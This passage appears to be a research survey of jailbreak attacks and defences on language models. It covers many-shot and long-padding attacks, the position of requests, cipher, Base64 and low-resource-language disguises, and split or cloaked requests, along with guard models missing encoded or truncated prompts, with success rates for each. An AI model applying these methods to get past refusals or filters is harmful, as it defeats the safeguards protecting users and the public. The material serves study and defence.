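| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 58 | 54.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 29 | 50.0 |

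For Llama-3.1-8B, the harmless text raised the number of successful requests from about 19 to 47 out of 80, far too large an increase to be due to chance. The increase for Gemini 2.0 Flash was only about five requests and could be due to chance. Gemini was much more vulnerable to harmful dialogues than to harmless text, which is further evidence that content matters as well as length.

Mistral-7B refused less often as the text grew longer, but its attack success rate (ASR) fell slightly. Shah and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of capability, with the model trying to answer more of the requests but answering them less well. A long prompt helps an attacker only if it weakens refusal more than it weakens the model's ability to do the task.

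### Where the request appears

The position of the request also mattered. In prompts of about 20,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B was most likely to comply when the request came first, and its ASR and non-refusal rate both fell as the request moved towards the end. Qwen2.5-7B was also most vulnerable to a request at the beginning. When the request was nearer the middle, Qwen refused least often but produced the fewest harmful answers, probably because it had missed the request.

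Shah and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a web-browsing agent based on GPT-4o, which complied more often when the harmful goal came before the other material in its prompt. They suggest that applications should put the user's question after any long document. This is easy to do, but it helps only where the application controls the order, because a user who can paste everything into a single message can still put the request first.

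Shah and colleagues found that on Llama-3.1-8B, passages on the same subject as the request raised the ASR much more than random HTML did, and concluded that relevance matters. But their comparison changes the format as well as the subject, and a textbook-style passage may also make a request look more legitimate. Kim's meaningless prose was unrelated to the questions and still had a large effect on Llama-3.1-70B, although that prompt also contained a jailbreak instruction.

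### Longer prompts or more attempts

An attacker with a limited number of tokens can send a few long prompts or many short ones. Sending many versions of a prompt and keeping any that succeeds is called best-of-N sampling. Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches by counting the tokens the target model has to process. They assumed that a request takes 100 tokens, so *B* tokens allow *B*/(100 + *L*) attempts if each includes *L* tokens of padding.

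With a budget of 10,000 tokens, an attacker can make 100 attempts of 100 tokens each, or 9 if each attempt also carries 1,000 tokens of padding. If each short attempt has a 1% chance of success, padding would have to raise that chance to about 11% for the 9 padded attempts to do as well overall.

In their results, padding was worth the extra tokens at every budget they considered. The best length was about 1,000 tokens for a budget of 10,000, and about 10,000 tokens for a budget of 50,000, which allows only five attempts. This makes sense if a model almost always refuses certain requests in their short form, since repeating them then achieves little.

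Shah and colleagues calculated these figures by running each request 100 times to estimate its chance of success, then working out what an attacker could expect from each budget. They left out the cost of writing the padding, reasoning that an attacker can write it once, in advance, with a cheaper model. That cost could be a large part of the total for an attacker who makes only a few attempts at each request.

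### Why length might weaken refusal

One explanation is that padding dilutes the model's attention. For each token the model processes, each attention head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on, and these weights add up to one. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 20-token request would get 20% of it in a 100-token prompt but 0.1% in a 20,000-token prompt. Real attention is far from even, which is how models can find a single fact in a long document. Shah and colleagues suggest that relevant padding draws attention away from the request, while irrelevant padding gets little attention and so has less effect.

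The evidence of dilution is more direct in guard models. *LongGuard* (2026) lengthened inputs containing a harmful passage in two ways, by surrounding the passage with harmless text or by repeating it. As the inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of harmful inputs the guards caught fell by about 51 percentage points with harmless text and 18 points with repetition. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking proportion of harmful text, though length had some effect of its own. A guard only has to classify text, so the result may not apply to a model that also has to answer it.

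Dilution can't fully explain jailbreaks. If a model attends too little to a request to recognise it as harmful, we might also expect it to answer badly, as Qwen2.5-7B did when the request was near the middle of the input. The attack works when the model still understands the request well enough to carry it out, so something else must make refusal fail more easily than comprehension.

Safety training on short prompts could cause this. According to Shah and colleagues, a refusal typically comes right after the harmful request in the training examples, so a request followed by thousands of tokens of other text is unfamiliar. This fits their finding that requests at the end of the prompt are the safest. It also fits earlier evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, since an unfamiliar prompt could make the answer begin differently.

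Anil's experiments don't clearly count against this explanation. Training on many-shot prompts didn't stop longer ones from working, but that training used at most ten dialogues. At 340 tokens each, these would total about 3,400 tokens, a twentieth of the longest attack. A better test, which Anil and colleagues did not run, would compare two copies of a model, one trained to refuse only in short prompts and the other trained to refuse at every length up to its full context window.

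A third explanation concerns the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how the representation of one harmful question changed as they put more harmful dialogues in front of it. They first drew a two-dimensional map from separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the question started among the harmful prompts, moved step by step towards the harmless ones, and was on the harmless side after 16 dialogues.

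Chen and colleagues argue that the dialogues act like temporary fine-tuning on harmful answers. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps, each of which makes a set of example answers more likely. They say that putting the same examples in a prompt shifts the model's internal representations in roughly the direction that those steps would, without changing its weights. They describe this as a proof, but it assumes that the prompt acts like a small fine-tuning step, which is what they need to show.

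Their formula also averages the effect over the number of dialogues. With a fixed step size, a hundred similar dialogues would shift the representation about as far as one, so the formula doesn't explain why more dialogues make the attack stronger. The observed drift is better evidence for the fine-tuning account than the derivation is, but the account applies only to harmful examples. It doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B became more compliant after reading harmless passages, which could not have taught it to give harmful answers.

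The three explanations are compatible, because drift describes what happens inside the model, while dilution and short training prompts are possible causes of it. In-context learning probably accounts for much of the effect of harmful dialogues, and some mixture of the other causes probably accounts for the effect of harmless text.

### SafeEnd

Chen and colleagues based a defence called SafeEnd on the idea of drift. After the user's question, the system that runs the model adds one fixed example of a harmful request followed by a refusal. This is meant to push the representation back towards the region where the model refuses. The method needs no training or access to the model's weights, and it added about 0.05 seconds per answer on Llama-3.1-8B.

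In many-shot attacks on HarmBench, SafeEnd reduced the ASR from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge was LlamaGuard-3, a guard model. SafeEnd also reduced the ASR to zero on all four models for two attacks that lead a model towards harmful content over several turns. Without SafeEnd, one of these attacks succeeded on GPT-4o 89.3% of the time.

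The example's effect depended heavily on its position. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same example left the ASR at 58.0% when it came at the start of the prompt and 42.5% when it came in the middle. Text close to where the answer begins seems to have much more influence on whether the model refuses. This helps explain why refusal examples at the start of the prompt had little effect in Anil's experiments, while warnings at both ends had a large effect.

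SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary use. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake, false refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.3% to 19.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. On a similar set called OKTest, Qwen's rate doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. Scores on general tests of ability fell slightly.

The paper is inconsistent about the length of the attacks. It describes the main results as coming from prompts with 32 dialogues, but elsewhere gives Qwen2.5-7B an undefended ASR of 22.0% at 32 dialogues and 39.5% only at 256. The defence did not weaken over that range, keeping the ASR at or below about 4% on the four models tested. But the main experiments didn't include an attacker who knew about the added example and wrote prompts to counteract it, so for now the low rates apply only to attacks designed for undefended models.

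Results without a defence also vary widely between studies. For many-shot jailbreaking on Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 63.5%, Shah and colleagues report 45.0%, and Kim and colleagues report zero for every prompt with 16 or more harmful dialogues from their main set. The studies used different dialogues, questions and judges, and Kim and colleagues had removed questions that models answered without an attack. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, so an ASR for "many-shot jailbreaking" means little without a description of the method.

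### Long conversations and newer models

These four studies tested models released between 2023 and 2025, and the success rates they report may not hold for newer models. Two studies from 2026 examine input length in other settings, but neither isolates its effect as well as adding padding to a fixed request does.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used a simulated user who kept pressing a model for harmful help. Nearly all the replies were safe in the opening turns, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh. After 30 or 40 turns, the simulated user's own messages were often harmless, yet the model's replies did not become safer to the same degree. Earlier requests and concessions may still have influenced the model, but according to the study, accumulated context need not be the only cause. A longer conversation gives a persistent user more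 attempts as well as adding more tokens.

The second study, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), tests 15 models that it describes as frontier systems, with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens. It splits a harmful goal into fragments, scatters them through a long text and ends with a neutral question that the model can answer only by putting the fragments together. This tests whether a model refuses a goal it has to infer, which is harder than recognising a plainly worded request in a long document.

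## Experiments on encoded and disguised instructions

A model that refuses a question in plain English may answer it when the question is translated into Zulu, written in a cipher or presented as part of an invented emergency. These disguises can work on the model itself, even when no filter screens its input. In 2023, researchers got past the refusals of the leading models with disguises as simple as machine translation. Newer models resist many of those disguises, but the improvement varies widely between developers, and attacks that combine several disguises still often work.

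### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for these failures. They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, the prompt may ask the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then unlikely.

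The second explanation, mismatched generalization, is that a model has abilities its safety training doesn't cover. A base model learns from a wide variety of text, including minor languages and computer encodings, while safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary language. Base64, for example, is an encoding that represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A model can learn to read it from web pages without ever seeing a refusal in it.

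Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak techniques on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' red-teaming. They labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, and counted only on-topic answers towards the attack success rate. When the requests were not disguised, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude answered none.

Both explanations got some support. Asking for an agreeable opening raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 to 22%, compared with only 6% for a neutral greeting. Rules against the usual wording of refusals gave a rate of 25%, and reversing those rules gave 0%. Base64 attacks succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude.

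The second explanation doesn't fully account for the Base64 result. On GPT-4, the ASR was only 9% when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the answer was. An encoded answer can't open with a familiar refusal phrase, so the attack probably exploited both weaknesses. The strongest combination of techniques reached 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data. This is a particular problem for mismatched generalization, because almost any unusual prompt that works could be described as lying outside the safety training, and nobody outside the companies can check.

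### Changes to characters

The mildest disguises alter only the spelling. When Wei and colleagues replaced letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, GPT-4 answered three of the 32 requests and Claude answered none. When they removed the vowels, GPT-4 answered five and Claude answered two. These effects are small, perhaps because misspelt text is common online and similar enough to ordinary writing that the models still refuse.

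Altered spelling seems more useful when it hides only the sensitive words in an otherwise normal prompt. In *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Sun, Lam and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of disguise and found that symbols inserted into key words were the most common kind in successful attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

### Ciphers and other encodings

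In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) held entire conversations in cipher. Their prompts told the model to act as a cipher expert, explained the cipher and included three enciphered examples of unsafe answers. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in English and Chinese on 11 categories of unsafe request, with 199 requests in each. GPT-4 judged the responses, and a human check on the crime category found that about 96% of its verdicts were correct.

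GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to English requests about crime 73.4% of the time when using the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and 55.3% of the time when using Morse code. It gave none without a cipher. Adding plain-text examples of unsafe answers, still without a cipher, raised the rate only to 1.0%.

Yuan and colleagues also tested a variant that kept the role and the unsafe examples but left all the text in plain English, telling the model only that the conversation would be in a cipher. GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers 70.9% of the time. They suggest that the model has a "secret cipher" of its own. A simpler reading is that the role and the examples together caused much of the unsafe behaviour, which would make this partly a case of competing objectives.

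Some encodings stopped working quickly. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tried Wei's Base64 attack on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and got an answer to only one of 520 harmful requests. They suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against the attack, although their requests also differed from Wei's.

Sun and colleagues later ran the cipher attack of Yuan and colleagues on 16 models, using the 100 harmful requests in the public set JBB-Behaviors. They also ran it on eight of those models with 200 requests from HarmBench. A trained classifier judged the answers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for seven models.

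| Model | JBB-Behaviors | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 33.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 1.5 |

On JBB-Behaviors, the attack also scored 0% on GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but 59% on Gemini 2.5 and 80% on DeepSeek-V3.2. The results for Llama and Qwen warrant caution. Both sets contain direct harmful requests, so the questions alone seem unlikely to explain why Llama's rate fell from 64% on one set to zero on the other. A difference in how the attack ran on each set is more likely.

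Other results for newer systems also conflict. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, found that encoding alone never succeeded on the chat services of DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, but filters may have stopped those prompts before they reached the main model. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that cipher attacks remain feasible through commercial models' ordinary interfaces, and gives example answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. These examples show that the attacks are possible but are little evidence of how often they work.

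### Other languages

A low-resource language has little text available for training. Yong and colleagues translated their 520 requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. They labelled the answers by hand, using the same three categories as Wei and colleagues.

| Language | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
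| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |

The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages. An attacker may therefore need up to four attempts per request to match it. The most effective single language had a success rate of 53%.

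GPT-4 hardly ever refused requests in Hmong. Its ASR was lower in Hmong than in Zulu only because two thirds of its Hmong answers were unclear. Some of these were nonsense or just translated the question. In others, GPT-4 had misread the request, for instance by taking "script" to mean a play rather than a computer program. If the model had known Hmong better but had no better safety training, it could have been more dangerous.

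Translation on its own has since become much less effective. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025 with 47 requests translated into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with rates of 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, another group had reported a rate of 83% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili on the larger set from which these requests came.

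Marx and Dunaiski then tried 55 conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. The average ASR was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans and 49% in isiZulu, so translating the conversations generally weakened the attack. Native speakers who corrected the translations and adapted to the model's replies raised the isiZulu rate to 62%. All the conversations had already succeeded against some model, which inflates the rates, but the comparison between languages suggests that the attacks succeeded mainly because they were gradual.

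Low-resource languages may still expose a gap in safety training, and researchers disagree about its cause. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues from three small open models and 23 languages that the models represent the harm internally but fail to refuse. According to *Minionese* (2026), an earlier study of 14 languages attributed the gap to the models' representations, which separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. If the first account is right, developers could connect refusal to a signal the model already computes, whereas under the second they would first have to teach the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

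### Framing and structure

Framing changes the apparent purpose of a request but not its language. The attacker may present the request as fiction, research or an emergency. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, a published method that rewrites requests persuasively had an ASR of 81% on DeepSeek-V3.2, 65% on GPT-4o, 23% on GPT-5-mini and 4% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on three newer Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Most attacks failed, but Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 harmful answers, Fable 5.1 gave 1,282 and Fable 5 gave 620. Persuasion accounted for most of the difference between the models.

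Training against one kind of framing may not help with other disguises. In 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless question framed in the same way, but it was still vulnerable to Base64-encoded attacks.

Structural disguises break a request into pieces that the model has to reassemble. In an early version, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the sensitive phrases in a request so that they could split them up. The attack's success rate was 34% on GPT-4 and 59% on Claude v1.3.

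Sun and colleagues' attack, structured semantic cloaking, combines structure with the other disguises. It presents the request as an important task, removes the key words and supplies them separately in disguised form. On JBB-Behaviors, its ASR averaged 89.4% across the 16 models, compared with 79.7% for the best earlier method they tried. It reached 50% on GPT-5-mini, where no earlier method exceeded 24%, and 63% on Claude Haiku 4.5, where an older attack that hides requests in computer code reached 76%.

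Sun and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the attack. The table shows the ASR in percent.

| Model | Full attack | No framing | Only misspelling or translation | Model writes out the decoded request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52 | 12 | 25 | 54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86 | 71 | 10 | 51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94 | 77 | 59 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 87 | 86 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

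GPT-5-mini depended most on the framing, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted the attack well when the disguised words were easy to decode. A developer who tests only one kind of disguise could therefore badly misjudge a model. The figures come from a single judge and have no confidence intervals, so gaps of a few points mean little.

### Whether models recover the request and then refuse

Sun and colleagues claim that recent models often detect the hidden intent of a disguised prompt and refuse for that reason. The cipher attack scored zero on GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which is consistent with this claim. But the attack would also score zero if a model failed to decode the prompt or refused anything that looked like a cipher.

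To separate these cases, a tester would have to check, for each prompt, whether the model had recovered the request before it refused. Sun and colleagues measured how often models recovered the hidden words, but as a separate rate, from runs in which they told the models to display those words. Microsoft's Phi-4 recovered the words less often than other models, so Sun and colleagues attribute its relatively low ASR to poor decoding rather than good safety training.

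The last column of the table is closer to a test of the claim. If recovering the request leads to refusal, writing it out in full should make refusal more likely. The ASR fell by 35 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 15 for Llama-3.3-70B, apparently because these models refuse more often when the request is written out, but it hardly changed for the other three models.

Sun and colleagues propose that timing also matters, because a model may have already started to comply by the time it has put the pieces of a request together. For 100 requests, they compared the probabilities that an answer would open with refusal or with agreement. Splitting up the requests made agreement more likely relative to refusal in models including Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-72B. However, their example of a split prompt also tells the model to open its answer agreeably. If the other prompts did the same, that instruction could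 explain part of the change.

### Why greater ability works both ways

A disguised request produces a harmful answer only if the model decodes it and then fails to refuse. If *d* is the chance that the model decodes the request and *r* is the chance that it refuses once it has done so, the chance of a harmful answer is roughly

*d*(1 − *r*)

A model of intermediate ability can be less safe against enciphered requests than either a weaker or a stronger one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a weak model decodes 5% of enciphered requests and refuses 10% of those, so that it complies with 4.5% overall. A stronger model that decodes 90% and refuses 30% of those complies with 63%. A third model that decodes 99% and refuses 98% of those complies with only about 2%.

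In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 often failed to give clear replies to encoded requests. It answered only 3% of the Base64 requests from Wei and colleagues, because 91% of its replies were unclear. When Yuan and colleagues wrote requests as numerical character codes, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers 37% of the time and GPT-4 did so 68% of the time. But only about half of GPT-3.5's replies made sense, compared with all of GPT-4's. Among the replies that made sense, GPT-3.5's were probably unsafe at least as often as GPT-4's.

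GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 could have low cipher scores because they can decode the requests and recognise them as harmful. A model that reasons before answering may write the request out in ordinary language, which its safety training covers. But being able to decode a request does not guarantee that a model will recognise the harm. DeepSeek-V3.2, released more than two years after GPT-4, still answered 80% of the enciphered requests. Wei and colleagues had predicted that larger models alone would not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms would need to be as sophisticated as the model.

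As models gain abilities, attackers also gain ways to disguise instructions. GPT-4 couldn't reliably read ROT13, a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places, and 62% of its replies to Wei's ROT13 prompts were unclear. Once a model learns to read such a cipher, a prompt that used to get an unclear reply may get an answer, unless the model has also become better at refusing.

### When a non-refusal is not a harmful answer

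A model that doesn't refuse may still give the attacker nothing useful. In one test by Sun and colleagues, Phi-4 misread a disguised request for abusive material about a group and instead wrote a campaign to promote gardening for elderly and disabled people. A judge that looked only for refusals would count this as a successful jailbreak. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests in African languages, counts such off-target answers separately and recommends reporting their rate alongside the jailbreak rate, since the jailbreak rate can be low because the model misunderstood the requests.

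Even an on-topic answer may be wrong, and few judges can tell whether instructions for something dangerous would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

(*B* − *J*) / *B*

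where *B* is the original model's accuracy before it was made to refuse, and *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it doesn't refuse. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks that were about equally good at preventing refusals. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy only slightly, but attacks in which another model repeatedly rewrote the prompt reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. An attack success rate based on refusals alone would make these attacks look equally dangerous.

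Ciphers can reduce a model's accuracy because the model has to decode the question as well as answer it. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. They applied each jailbreak to harmless biology questions, tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

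Much of the difference came from decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and in a sample of transcripts, success at decoding was strongly correlated with accuracy (*r* = 0.79). Performance also fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that models reason poorly when they have to write their reasoning in cipher, even if they can translate the cipher accurately.

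Because the questions were harmless, these figures measure how well a model can answer when the text is disguised, not whether it would answer a harmful request. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current filters. Still, garbled answers gave developers some accidental protection against ciphers in 2023, which is disappearing as models improve. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe to release.

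## Tests of filter models on encoded and very long prompts

Some guard models miss encoded prompts because they can't decode the text, and others because they aren't given enough time to decode it. Guards miss very long prompts when they process only a small part of the text or fail to detect a short harmful passage among thousands of harmless words. Testing the guards directly helps separate these causes, and shows that a guard can do well on an ordinary benchmark and still miss most disguised prompts.

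### Inability and lack of resources

Fairoze and colleagues distinguish two ways for a guard to fail on an encoded prompt. In what they call capability asymmetry, the main model can read the encoding but the guard can't, however much time it has. In resource asymmetry, the guard could decode the text in principle but lacks the computing time or the context window. A developer can fix the first problem by training a better guard, but the second remains as long as the guard has to use far fewer computing resources than the main model.

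The proofs based on time-lock puzzles describe a gap of the second kind. Fairoze and colleagues looked for it in real systems, using simple encodings that ordinary models can undo. Their attack has two versions. Timed-release prompts take many steps to decode, while spaced-release prompts make the text many times longer. Neither has the mathematical guarantee of a real time-lock puzzle, so a guard trained on one of these encodings might learn to recognise it quickly.

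They suggest telling the two explanations apart by checking whether a guard detects the attack when given unlimited time. If it does, its earlier failure was due to a lack of resources; otherwise, it lacks the ability.

### Scores for 14 guards

The team tested 14 openly available guards, ranging from 22 million to 671 billion parameters. Some were small classifiers built to detect attacks, and others were general language models instructed to act as guards. For each type of attack, the team used 4,000 prompts, with each of 100 harmful requests appearing in 40 variations.

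The table shows the mean score nine of the guards gave each type of prompt, where 1 means certainly malicious. The threshold is the cut-off that best separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts on a benchmark of 3,930 prompts. The older cipher attack requires the model to reply in cipher too.

| Guard | Parameters | Threshold | Plain request | Known jailbreak | Older cipher attack | Timed-release | Spaced-release | Delay (ms) |
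|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 86M | 0.9999 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 52 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 86M | 0.9982 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 277 |
| PIGuard | 184M | 0.4966 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 6 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 0.0076 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 201 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, no reasoning | 8B | 0.6927 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 68 |
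| YuFeng-XGuard, reasoning | 8B | 0.8106 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 579 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 32B | 0.9300 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 1,463 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 0.8500 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 0.9500 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 3,486 |

These scores mean little without each guard's threshold. ShieldGemma's 0.01 for the older cipher attack is above its threshold, while DeepSeek-R1's 0.85 is below its own. The scores are also means, so they don't show how many prompts a guard caught. R1 would average 0.85 if it scored 85 prompts in 100 at 1 and the rest at 0, so its mean could be below the threshold even though it caught 85% of the prompts. ShieldGemma would average 0.01 if it scored one prompt in 100 at 1 and the rest at 0, so its mean could be above the threshold even though it caught only 1%.

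The large differences are still informative. Thirteen of the 14 guards gave known jailbreaks a mean score of at least 0.95, but only three gave timed-release prompts a mean above 0.5. A guard's benchmark result was a poor guide to its performance in these tests. PIGuard had the best benchmark result, with a 92.5% chance of scoring a random jailbreak above a random harmless prompt, but its mean score was below its threshold for three of the five types of input.

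PIGuard's scores also suggest that a guard can flag an encoded prompt without decoding it. PIGuard gave timed-release prompts a score of 0.96 and the older cipher attack 0.11, although Fairoze and colleagues report using the same cipher for both in their tests on chat services. A classifier that could decode the text should have flagged both, so PIGuard was probably reacting to the wording around the cipher.

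### The older and newer Prompt Guard

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 does slightly better than its predecessor on the benchmark but far worse on encoded text. The mean score fell from 1.00 to 0.02 for the older cipher attack and from 0.99 to 0.21 for timed-release prompts, which Fairoze and colleagues call a severe regression.

This may partly reflect a change in the guard's purpose. According to the model card, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the new version flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. That accounts for its low score on plain harmful requests, which don't try to override anything. Meta also dropped a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, because it found the category too broad to be useful.

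Prompt Guard 1, the older guard, may have flagged encoded text simply because it looked odd. Its best threshold was 0.9999, which suggests that it also gave many harmless prompts scores close to 1. The only encoded prompts Fairoze and colleagues scored were attacks, so their results can't show whether Prompt Guard 1 was better at detecting attacks or just more likely to flag any unusual text. To find out, a tester would have to give both guards harmless text in the same ciphers, such as a pupil's cryptography homework.

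### Whether more computing helps

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 offer the best comparison, because R1 is a reasoning model built on V3 and is the same size. V3 wrote an average of 23 tokens per prompt and gave timed-release prompts a score of 0.05, while R1 wrote 2,396 tokens and gave them 0.95. This supports the resource explanation, although R1's extra training may also have made it better at decoding.

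Reasoning didn't help every guard. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard 8B scored timed-release prompts at 0.14 without reasoning and 0.00 with it. Qwen3-32B improved only from 0.29 to 0.46. These models may have stopped reasoning too early or been unable to decode the text. A direct test would have each guard write out the decoded prompt, with no time limit, before classifying it.

The distinction hardly applies to small classifiers such as Prompt Guard. They perform a fixed amount of computation on each input to produce a score, so they cannot use extra time.

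On the chat services of DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, timed-release prompts nearly always worked, while encoding alone failed. Fairoze and colleagues classed all 36 failures, 12 on each service, as cases in which the main model didn't understand the cipher. They also cite the difference between the two attacks as evidence that resources are the problem, but it shows that timed-release prompts are easier for the main model to follow and provides little evidence about the filters.

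R1 succeeded but was slow, taking about 3.5 seconds per prompt, 74 times as long as V3. The delays also depend on the test setup, since the 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 took 267 milliseconds, longer than some models hundreds of times its size. R1 probably took longer than its average on encoded prompts, which needed tens of thousands of tokens. At its average speed in these tests, about 690 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens would take 29 seconds.

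### Truncation and splitting

A plainly worded request can also get past a guard model if the prompt is long enough. Prompt Guard 2 has a context window of 512 tokens, which covers about 5% of a 10,000-token prompt. A developer can cut the prompt to fit the window (truncation) or split it into chunks and check each one.

Truncation saves computation but leaves most of a long prompt unchecked. If the guard reads only the first 512 tokens, an attacker can put the request at the end, and if it reads only the last 512, the request can go at the beginning. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) gives an example from outside jailbreaking, in which a guard that reads 256 tokens had to check an answer against a passage placed before it. Truncation removed the question and the answer from every input longer than 1,000 tokens, so the guard never received the answers it was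 supposed to check. With the truncation fixed, the guard still performed at about the level of chance because its method of comparing texts was too coarse for the task.

Meta's *Prompt Guard* documentation recommends splitting long prompts and scanning the parts in parallel. A 10,000-token prompt needs 20 chunks of up to 512 tokens, which takes about 20 times the computation of scanning one chunk, though with enough hardware the delay need not grow much. A request split across two chunks may look harmless in both. If each chunk overlaps the next by half, every passage of up to 256 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk, but the number of chunks rises to 39.

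Overlap between chunks doesn't help when the parts of a request are far apart. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that guards can approve every chunk of a prompt whose harmful meaning appears only when the main model reads the whole prompt.

Splitting also multiplies false alarms, because a guard normally blocks the prompt if any chunk looks harmful. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and that these errors are independent. The chance that it blocks a harmless prompt of 20 chunks is

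1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

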